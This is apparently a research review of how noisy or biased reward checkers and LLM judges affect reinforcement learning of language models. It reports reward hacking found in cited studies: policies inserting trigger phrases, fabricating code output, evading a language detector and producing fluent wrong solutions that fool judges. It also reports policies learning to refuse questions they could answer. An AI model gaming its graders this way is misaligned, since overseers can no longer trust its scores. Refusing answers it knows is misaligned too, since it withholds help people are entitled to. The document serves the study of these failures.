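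Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 12,769 problems whose reference answers were all wrong, taken from the same model's earlier mistakes. Its accuracy ended 9.0 points below the clean run's on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points below it on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong answers did less damage, with an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong.

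During training, the policy received an average reward 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one. It already tended to give the wrong answers in that key, so it found the rewarded answers easily and became more confident in them. When a problem's key is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer on every pass. These errors therefore accumulate over repeated passes, whereas random reversals partly cancel.

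Zhu and Kang found a similar drop in accuracy from human errors in training data. They checked 600 training examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

Both sides can be right, because they studied different errors. A wrong answer key resembles a judge's stable errors, and Zhu and Kang's results are good evidence that such errors harm training. Their objection to random reversals doesn't apply to a judge's sampling noise, because that noise changes from call to call.

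The dispute also concerns an earlier paper, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even with random rewards or wrong answer keys. As Zhu and Kang describe it, a model trained on a completely wrong key came within 5 points of the clean run on MATH-500. They examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. After a fuller check, mostly by GPT-5 models, they discarded 16.4% of the dataset, and the gap to the clean run on the remaining problems was 9 points.

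This weakens the result for wrong answer keys but does not test the one for random rewards. Zhu and Kang trained on random answers, for example a random whole number as the solution to each problem, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. But a random answer key still favours a particular answer, unlike a reward decided by a coin toss. The closest tests of a coin toss are the runs with 50% errors. Accuracy barely changed for Rad and colleagues and collapsed for Lv and colleagues, so random rewards do not generally improve accuracy.

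Random rewards can change a policy systematically through clipping. Plesner and colleagues analyse the case where an advantage is equally likely to be positive or negative. In their runs, the clipping limits for a token's new probability were 0.80 and 1.28 times the old one. Between these limits, positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above 1.28, only negative advantages have an effect, and they lower the probability. Below 0.80, only positive advantages have an effect, and they raise it. The average update therefore moves the probability back towards its old value. This effect does not depend on which answers are right, but it may change how the model writes. Shao and colleagues suggested that the gains came from reasoning habits the models had acquired before reinforcement learning, which would also fit the 70.21% that Lv and colleagues reached by rewarding phrases.

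### Correcting for known error rates

The correction that El Mansouri and colleagues derived for known error rates has four steps:

1. Measure the error rates on labelled examples. The team set aside 20% of its training problems and changed the numbers in half of the correct solutions to make wrong ones. The share of right solutions that the checker accepts is a, the share of wrong ones is b, and J is a − b.
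2. Replace each reward r with (r − b) ÷ J.
3. Subtract the group's mean. In Dr. GRPO, the result is the advantage.
4. In GRPO, divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that exact rewards would have had. With m as the mean of the corrected rewards, the errors add [m × a × (1 − a) + (1 − m) × b × (1 − b)] ÷ J² to the variance, so the method subtracts this amount before taking the square root.

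Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones, so J = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. An accepted response gets a corrected reward of 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1 ÷ 0.7 = −0.14. A right response then gets an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one gets an average of 0.

If the checker accepts five responses in a group of eight, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.547. The errors account for 0.291 of that, leaving a variance of 0.256 and a standard deviation of 0.51. The accepted responses get an advantage of +1.06 and the rejected ones −1.77, compared with +0.72 and −1.21 under ordinary GRPO.

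Every advantage in the group grows in magnitude by 46%, and none changes sign. The method uses the checker's error rates but can't identify which verdicts are wrong, so training still discourages a correct response that the checker rejected, and does so more strongly than before. In Dr. GRPO, with one pair of error rates for all problems, the correction divides every advantage by J. Multiplying the weight of the KL penalty by J and dividing the learning rate by J would give the same update.

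The correction helped in all ten comparisons on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO and random reversals, although it usually recovered only part of the loss. At the higher error level in the table, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 62.2% to 68.3%, compared with 74.3% in the clean run. At the lower level, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction, 5 points above its clean run. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also help the model generalise. But the correction is designed to recover the clean update, so a result this far above the clean run could instead mean that accuracy varies by several points between runs.

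Their GRPO experiments support the same conclusion. In one variant, they applied step 2 but then divided by the ordinary standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which cancels the correction. This variant is therefore equivalent to using no correction, but with one reward model its accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% without correction. The 3.7-point gap is probably due to chance. When they used trained reward models instead of random reversals, the full correction improved accuracy by 0.1 to 6.7 points, and many of these gains were no larger than 3.7 points.

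There are also conditions under which the method breaks down:

- **Easy problems in GRPO.** If the same checker accepts seven of eight responses, the estimated variance in step 4 is 0.255 − 0.342, which is negative. The method then substitutes a small positive number, and a very small one would produce enormous advantages.
- **Error rates that vary.** A single pair of rates is an average over all problems. It can be wrong for any one of them, and it can become outdated as the policy changes. Solutions with altered numbers may also be easier to catch than the policy's own mistakes.
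- **Shared errors.** Step 4 assumes that the errors in a group are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the errors of rule-based checkers in 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers. They had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts contained only as much independent error as 1.7. Some of this correlation may arise because certain problems are harder to check than others.

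Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on an answer key with 50% wrong answers. It brought no consistent improvement, even though they gave it the true error rates. When the key is wrong on a problem, the checker scores a wrong answer above the right one, and no positive scaling factor can reverse that order. A judge's sampling noise fits the method's assumptions better because separate calls produce independent errors.

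### From reversed rewards to a judge's noise

The signal share from the theory gives a rough way to compare these experiments with a real judge. Suppose the policy is right half the time and errors reverse a share p of single rewards. Right responses then earn 1 − p on average and wrong ones p, so the expected rewards have a standard deviation of (1 − 2p) ÷ 2. Single rewards have a standard deviation of 1 ÷ 2. The signal share is the square of the ratio:

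signal share = (1 − 2p)².

The next table gives the error rate that matches a given amount of judge noise, calculated with this formula. The last two rows start from the signal share of 0.23 estimated earlier from Yagubyan's scores.

| Judge's scores | Signal share | Matching error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise equal to the spread of expected scores, one call | 0.50 | 15% |
| The same judge, four calls averaged | 0.80 | 5% |
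| Estimate from Yagubyan's scores, one call | 0.23 | 26% |
| The same judge, four calls averaged | 0.54 | 13% |

For the noisier judge, averaging four calls is like cutting the error rate from 26% to 13%. El Mansouri and colleagues covered a similar range in their GSM8K runs. When the two error rates averaged 25%, Qwen3-0.6B lost 8.4 points and Llama-3.2-1B lost 12.7. When they averaged 15%, the models lost 4.9 and 5.9 points. If judge noise had the same effect, averaging four calls would recover about 4 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama.

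Applying these results to judge scores requires a large assumption, because the errors differ. A reversed reward is wrong by the full width of the scale, and in these experiments every response of the same kind was equally likely to receive one. A judge's scores usually vary by a fraction of the scale, and they vary most on borderline responses. Misranking two responses of nearly equal quality should do less harm than marking a right answer wrong. But GRPO magnifies even small false differences between equally good responses.

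The version in which Plesner and colleagues reversed single tests most closely resembles a rubric, since a judge that checks criteria one by one can also get one wrong and the rest right. For a response that passes all three tests, these errors give the reward a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.30 when all its tests are reversed together. Yet performance fell by similar amounts, 3.0 to 4.6 points when single tests were reversed and 3.6 to 3.9 points when all were reversed together. With so few runs this is weak evidence, but it suggests that smaller errors are not proportionally less harmful under GRPO.

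Lv and colleagues also tested graded rewards on open-ended questions, using trained reward models that identified the better of two responses 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the 85% model to the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and to the one trained with the 65% model by 25%. The weakest model's scores were also bunched around the middle of the scale, with about a third of the variance of the best model's. But a trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score each time, so its errors are stable and the experiment provides little evidence about noise that changes between calls.

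## Random error against bias: experiments that compare them

Two studies compared random and patterned errors within the same training setup. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds to an exact arithmetic checker. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies with real judges and with an answer key that rejected right answers at random. Random errors did some damage in both studies, but the worst patterned errors did far more.

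### Patterned errors in an exact checker

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four responses per problem. No problem appeared twice, so the models couldn't memorise the checker's mistakes on particular problems.

The random errors reversed a fixed share of the verdicts, whatever the response contained. The patterned errors depended on the response. Some versions of the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, and others accepted every response that contained a certain word. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right and OLMo 16.2%.

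| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 20% of right answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random: rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Patterned: rejects right answers in one common layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Patterned: accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
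| Patterned: accepts any response with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Patterned: accepts any response with a certain programming term | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors slow the policy's learning but leave its final accuracy about the same. This fits the results for Qwen, which lost at most 3.4 points. It fits OLMo less well, which finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers. A longer run might have closed that gap.

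With the near-miss error, accuracy rose and then plateaued. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, because almost all of them were close enough. Nearly every group of responses then had tied rewards, so the policy stopped learning. The polite opening led to a similar plateau. The policy added the opening to its responses and kept its mostly correct reasoning.

The programming term made the policy's answers almost always wrong, because the policy began writing imitation code and making up the code's output rather than just inserting the term into its usual solutions.

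The simple theory of Rad and colleagues predicts collapse only when Youden's J is negative. J never fell below zero here, because the faulty checker still accepted every right answer, so the theory does not account for this collapse. In their equation, Rad and colleagues assume that the policy can shift directly from wrong answers to right ones, but here the reward favoured a way of writing that rarely produced right answers.

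The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. The checker that caused the collapse accepted very few wrong answers at first, because the untrained policy rarely used the programming term. The checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random began with a much higher error rate, but Qwen still reached 82.2% when trained with it.

In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the accepted range. This lowered the initial error rate but made the results worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate because the reward was one-sided.

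One checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost all right answers. Qwen got around it by answering in Chinese, and OLMo by misleading the language detector. Both policies then learned the arithmetic after a delay.

### Which patterns a policy exploits

Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's conditional advantage to predict whether the pattern leads to a plateau or a collapse. They compute every response's advantage with the exact checker, then average the advantages of the responses that contain the pattern. Suppose one of four responses to a problem is right. Its exact advantage is +1.73, and the three wrong ones get −0.58 each. The pattern's conditional advantage on this problem is +0.58 if the pattern appears in the right response and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in two wrong ones.

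They then chose about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained policy's responses, and trained one model for each, with a checker that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of these runs show the typical outcomes:

| Share of responses with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
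| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that correlate with correct answers spread during training and cause a plateau. A common phrase that correlates with wrong answers causes a collapse, but a rarer one does little harm because training towards correct answers eliminates it before the policy can exploit it.

The starting policy therefore matters as much as the checker. When Egashira and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it never produced the programming term, and training went as well as with the exact checker. Some patterns are also hard for a policy to produce reliably. When the checker accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, it usually kept accepting less than 30% of wrong answers, and this only delayed the policy's improvement.

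In the test most relevant to judge noise, the checker accepted responses with the programming term only some of the time. At an 80% acceptance rate, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the term at all, and training was close to normal.

Egashira and colleagues don't explain this result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, attributes it to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage depends only on the exact rewards, so it can't change with how often the faulty checker accepts the term.

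A more likely reason is that the term earned too little reward. At 50%, a wrong response with the term earned 0.5 on average, so an honest attempt earned more on average once the policy was right over half the time. Qwen could reach that point early, almost entirely by becoming less random. Before training, it was right 20.6% of the time at the training temperature of 1, but 53.3% of the time at a temperature of 0.6.

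An unreliable pattern also leaves some signal after the policy has adopted it. If the checker always accepts right responses and accepts wrong responses containing the term with probability p, then J among responses containing the term is 1 − p. When p is 1, J is 0, so a policy that always uses the term has nothing to learn from. When p is 0.8, J is 0.2, which may be why Qwen's accuracy in the 80% run fell at first and then began to recover after about step 100.

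These results suggest another reason to be careful with majority votes over repeated judge calls. If a judge accepts a certain kind of wrong response on 80% of independent calls, a majority vote of nine calls accepts it 98% of the time, which makes the flaw more consistent and easier to exploit. Using the fraction of calls that accept the response as the reward would avoid this. Egashira and colleagues tested neither method.

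Using the exact checker on every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

### Judges with stable errors and no sampling noise

Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. They did 814 runs, most with 750 training questions and 120 steps of GRPO.

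The judges were asked whether an answer was correct. The training software read the probability that the reply would begin with "yes" and accepted the answer if this probability passed a threshold. Because no reply was sampled, essentially all of the judges' errors would recur if the same answer were judged again.

At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers, which required a threshold of about 0.98 when the Qwen judge scored Llama's answers.

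The strict judges rejected many right answers, and did so more often for some kinds of question than for others. They accepted 13% to 45% of the policies' right answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, and 54% to 92% of those about present-day states. Yue and Vance tested how this affected the policies, using 270 former states and 65 present-day ones that were not in the training questions. The table shows how many of each policy's right answers about former-state capitals turned into refusals after training.

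| Source of the reward | Qwen policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Answer key with random rejections | 19% | 50% |
| Qwen judge, strictest threshold | 82% | 98% |
| Majority of five judges, equally strict | 85% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, default threshold | 0% | 0% |

Policies trained with the strict Qwen judge refused only 4% and 1% of the present-day capitals they had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the reply "I don't know", the policies trained with strict judges gave the right capital for 90% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former states they had refused, so they had not forgotten most of those capitals.

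The random rejections are the closest thing in this study to judge noise, because a new random draw determined which right answers were rejected each time. Yue and Vance compared runs in which the policies said "I don't know" about equally often overall, so the gaps between 19% and 82% for Qwen and between 50% and 98% for Llama come from which answers the judge rejected.

Sampling noise averages to zero, whereas the control's random rejections lower the expected reward of every right answer. If the key rejects 40% of right answers, an answer with a 75% chance of being right earns 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 on average, which is less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". Sampling noise would not change which response earns more on average, so the 19% and 50% probably overstate its effect. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out runs that ended with the policy refusing nearly everything, including 17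 of the 91 runs with random rejections.

### Twelve verdicts that decided a category

Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, and each policy answered 12 of them correctly before training. The strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of the Llama policy's correct answers and all 12 of the Qwen policy's.

To test whether these few verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied the rejections of another judge, Mistral-Nemo, onto the training questions. They then set only the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand.

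| Rejected answers among the twelve | Qwen policy refuses | Llama policy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 31% |
| 4 | 41% | 85% |
| 8 | 81% | 91% |
| 12 | 76% | 97% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, and some pairs differed widely. When none of the twelve answers was rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other 54%. The contrast was even larger with rejections copied from the Qwen judge at a looser threshold. Three Llama runs then refused an average of 5% of the capitals when the twelve answers were accepted and 90% when they were rejected. These policies said "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of ordinary test questions.

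The policies became more extreme than their judges. At the strictest threshold, Llama followed a tendency in its judge's verdicts much more consistently than the judge did, refusing 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted.

Standard measures did not reveal the problem. Policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections. The strict judges changed which answers the policies withheld, but had little effect on how many. Yue and Vance recommend taking answers that the policy gives consistently and counting, before training, how many the judge rejects for each kind of question.

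### Stable errors without a pattern

Some stable errors don't spread to new questions. In one set of runs, Yue and Vance decided which wrong answers to accept by using a hash, a function whose outputs look random but never change for the same input. The hash accepted a fixed 35% of the possible pairs of question and wrong answer. The errors were perfectly repeatable, but they had no pattern that a policy could recognise.

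After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, but 35% to 36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward on each training question.

Yue and Vance compare several kinds of error on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A ratio of 0 means the effect did not carry over to new questions, and 1 means it carried over in full.

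| Error | Carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by the hash | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
| Accepts the wrong answers that one particular judge accepts | 0.09 |
| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge rejects | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers on certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

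A policy also needs to see questions repeatedly to memorise a judge's scattered errors. With a lenient judge, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 percentage points on the policy's second pass through the questions, and by a total of 24 to 28 points by the fifth. By contrast, patterned rejections had about the same effect whether the policy saw 3,840 questions once or 750 questions about five times. A training run that never repeats a prompt is therefore fairly safe from scattered stable errors but still exposed to bias.

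Scattered errors can still do harm on new questions if they make answering unrewarding in general. The answer key for the NQ-open dataset rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, across all kinds of question, because it listed too few accepted wordings. The Llama policies learned to say "I don't know" to 70% of new questions, and four of the six Qwen runs ended up giving that reply to every question.

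The error rate within a pattern also matters. When the grader rejected 80% of the right answers on certain kinds of question, refusals on new questions of those kinds rose by 39 percentage points, compared with 10 points when it rejected 50%. The rewards explain much of this difference. "I don't know" receives 0.5, while an answer that is certainly right receives an average of 0.2 under 80% rejection and 0.5 under 50% rejection.

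### A panel that shared the error

The panel in the table of former-state capitals accepted an answer if at least three of its five judges did. It was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that it ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one was 0.96 for the Qwen policy's answers, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for single judges, and 0.90 for the Llama policy's answers, compared with 0.82 to 0.87. Policies trained with the panel still learned to refuse 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals, about as many as with the Qwen judge alone.

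The judges came from different developers but often rejected the same right answers. When any one judge rejected a right answer on the dataset that contained these questions, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The panel therefore rejected ten or eleven of the twelve decisive training answers.

Because the panel separated right from wrong answers better, it could also have used a looser threshold without accepting more wrong answers than single judges did at their middle setting. It would then have rejected only two of the twelve answers for the Qwen policy and four for Llama. Yue and Vance calculated this but did not train with the looser threshold.

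Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, caused no refusals of known capitals. It ran at its default threshold, so its greater knowledge, its leniency or both could explain the result. Strictness alone can cause such refusals. The Qwen judge caused none when it was given the reference answer, but it caused some when Yue and Vance also forced it to accept only 35% of answers.

### Biases in judges that grade full solutions

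Wang and colleagues studied biases in rewards by training Qwen3-4B on rubric scores from a Qwen3.5-27B judge. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a second copy of the judge model detected a chosen feature in the response. They tested each of four features on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings.

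To explain the timing, they computed an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. This is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

| Tasks | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
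| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | A certain format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | A certain tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that tended to appear in good responses spread sooner, as did phrases with a positive conditional advantage in the arithmetic experiments. Once a feature began to spread, the difficulty of producing it limited its growth. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the favoured format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format also spread most slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare in their kind of task for the policy to discover in time.

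The biases also reduced what the policy learned. Before training, the policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a test of health answers. Training without the added bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied errors that judges already have. Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems, and the judge rated each solution without seeing the right answer. The reward came from the probability of "yes", so it also had no sampling noise. The experiments covered 12 combinations of policy and judge, with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

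At the start, every judge could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. With thresholds that accepted 80% of right answers, the judges accepted 16% to 56% of wrong ones, which gives a J between about 0.25 and 0.64. The theory predicts steady improvement if those rates stay fixed, but by steps 101 to 150 the judges were accepting 47% to 99% of wrong answers.

No combination raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, and accuracy fell with weak judges. With a one-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy dropped from 33% to 2%. With exact rewards, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points with exact rewards, which could be due to chance, so its lack of progress may have had other causes.

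Most of the solutions that fooled the judges were fluent and confident but had a wrong setup or an arithmetic error. Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones at the start tended to be exploited less in the later steps, with a correlation of −0.69. Judges of similar size still differed greatly. On a scale from 0 (no more wrong answers accepted than at the start) to 1 (all wrong answers accepted), the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

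In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. Their measure is exposure, the share of the policy's responses that show a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. If a judge wrongly accepts one pattern 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, but the policy produces the second four times as often, the second has 2.7 times the exposure.

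In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure came first, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Lyu and colleagues had planted the 14 patterns through fine-tuning because only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses showed any of them. Policies without the planted patterns did not exploit the judge within 300 steps.

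Exploitation also occurred only on hard prompts. When most responses in a group fail, an accepted exploit receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation causes this, and it also gives a single noisy score a lot of weight in a nearly tied group.

### Structure and rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of errors affects training more than their rate. In the studies reviewed, random errors usually only delayed learning, whereas wrong acceptances that the policy could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse.

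The experiments with patterned errors support this if "rate" means the error rate before training. A patterned error becomes more frequent during training, because the policy produces more of the responses that the judge gets wrong. By the time accuracy stalled in the arithmetic runs, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, which explains why learning stopped. The pattern determines how the error rate changes, so measuring the rate repeatedly on the policy's latest responses would reveal much of the danger that a single early measurement misses.

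Some systematic errors do little harm because the policy can't exploit them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared models trained on 250 short Python tasks with about three tests each to models trained with about a hundred other tests per task. The small test sets accepted the same wrong programs every time, which raised the reward during training by 8.37 points. After 400 steps, the two groups differed by 0.20 points on new tasks, and the data ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

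The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of faulty program, and the policies did not converge on a trick that worked across tasks. Each error was specific to a particular task, much like the scattered errors of Yue and Vance. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger test sets improved their ability little, so larger models or longer runs could still show harm from these errors.

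Random errors can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning. Gupta and Joshi point to this effect in runs with a fixed number of steps or a KL penalty, as in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues. Most real training runs have a fixed budget, so slower learning leaves them with lower final accuracy. OLMo lost 13.5 points to random rejections, nearly as many as the 16.4 that Qwen lost to the near-miss pattern.

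A judge's overall accuracy still helps predict whether training will improve the policy. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than before training, and judges with 92% or more improved it. The survey's evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

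### From short answers to long responses

Several of these results depend on features that training on long, open-ended responses usually lacks. The former-state refusals required a safe alternative, "I don't know", with a fixed reward of 0.5. Without it, a judge biased against claims about a topic would lower the scores of all responses to a prompt about that topic. If it lowered them equally, GRPO would remove the error by subtracting the group's mean score. The bias could still affect training if some responses avoided it, for example by hedging or changing the subject, but none of these experiments tested that.

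Yue and Vance looked for a similar effect in a more open task. Two untrained models responded to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the responses. The judges' rejections of harmless responses did not cluster in particular categories, so there was no pattern for a policy to learn, and Yue and Vance did not train one on this task.

Memorised errors probably matter less for long responses, because a policy can easily repeat a three-word wrong answer but rarely writes the same long response twice. Errors about style or form carry over to other prompts more easily, because a policy can use the same style for any prompt. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the effect of a reward for long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs.

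The way a bias enters the reward also matters. In the arithmetic task, the trigger words replaced the verdict, so right and wrong responses received the same reward once they all contained a trigger word. A rubric judge is more likely to add a bonus to the score for a favoured feature. Once every response in a group has the feature, the bonus cancels and differences in quality count again. An additive bias can still do harm. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, scores without the bonus stalled or fell after exploitation began, perhaps because the feature itself made responses worse.

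Long responses often need a judge that writes a critique before scoring, and its scores have both sampling noise and bias. The judges that Yue and Vance and Wang used had essentially no sampling noise, and none of these studies varied the number of calls to a biased judge. They show how much harm bias can do on its own, but not how much a policy gains when averaging removes the noise and leaves the bias.

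## Training runs with real judges: steadier scores and better policies

No published training run appears to change only how many times one judge scores each response. The closest evidence comes from runs that changed the judge's output format or combined two judges. Some of these changes produced better policies, but each also altered the judge's stable errors, the number of tied scores, or both.

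### How much the choice of judge matters

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges and the same rubrics. Each judge read the whole rubric and returned one rating without an explanation. Every run had 100 steps of GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The team tested the medical policies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, later regraded the responses of some policies.

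| Judge or judges in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with mask | 0.347 | 0.322 |
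| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, with mask | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The best single judge beat the worst by 0.043, slightly more than the worst judge's gain over the untrained policy.

Part of that difference comes from bias towards long responses. On a shorter test of 1,000 prompts, which cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, below the untrained policy's 0.266. About 97% of its responses reached the limit, compared with 4% before training. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run halved response length and raised the score on this test from 0.296 to 0.314. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes the same problem with a Claude Sonnet judge, which rewarded longer responses and led more of the policy's outputs to hit the token limit. In that study, policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter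 judge were about as good as those trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge.

The judge's accuracy matters too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained with two different judges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92%. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order for these two judges, but they also used GPT-4o-mini as their grader.

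### Weighting two judges by confidence

A policy trained on the plain mean of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 of the policies trained on each judge alone. Liu and colleagues then tried two refinements.

The first reads the probability that a judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5. Gemini's interface does not provide these probabilities, so the team used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. With p(k) as the probability of rating k, each judge has

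expected rating E = sum of k × p(k)

variance V = sum of (k − E)² × p(k)

weight c = 1 ÷ (1 + V).

A judge that puts all its probability on one rating gets a weight of 1, and a less certain judge gets a lower weight. The reward from two judges is

reward = (c₁ × E₁ + c₂ × E₂) ÷ (c₁ + c₂) ÷ 5.

Here is an invented example for one response:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | E | V | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
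| Judge 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Judge 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The weighted mean of the expected ratings is 3.73, so the reward is 0.746. Equal weights would give 0.730, so the weighting makes little difference here, even though the second judge is far less certain than the first.

Using expected ratings removes sampling noise from both judges' scores, since neither judge writes an explanation before its rating. But the policy trained with both judges this way scored 0.330, slightly below the policies trained with either judge alone and no better than training with one judge that returned whole-number ratings.

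### Masking disputed responses

The second refinement ignores responses on which the judges strongly disagree. On a five-point scale,

disagreement = (higher rating − lower rating) ÷ 4.

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, usually 0.30, the response's reward becomes the mean of the unmasked rewards in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so it has no direct effect on the policy. In the invented example, the disagreement is 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225, so the response keeps its reward.

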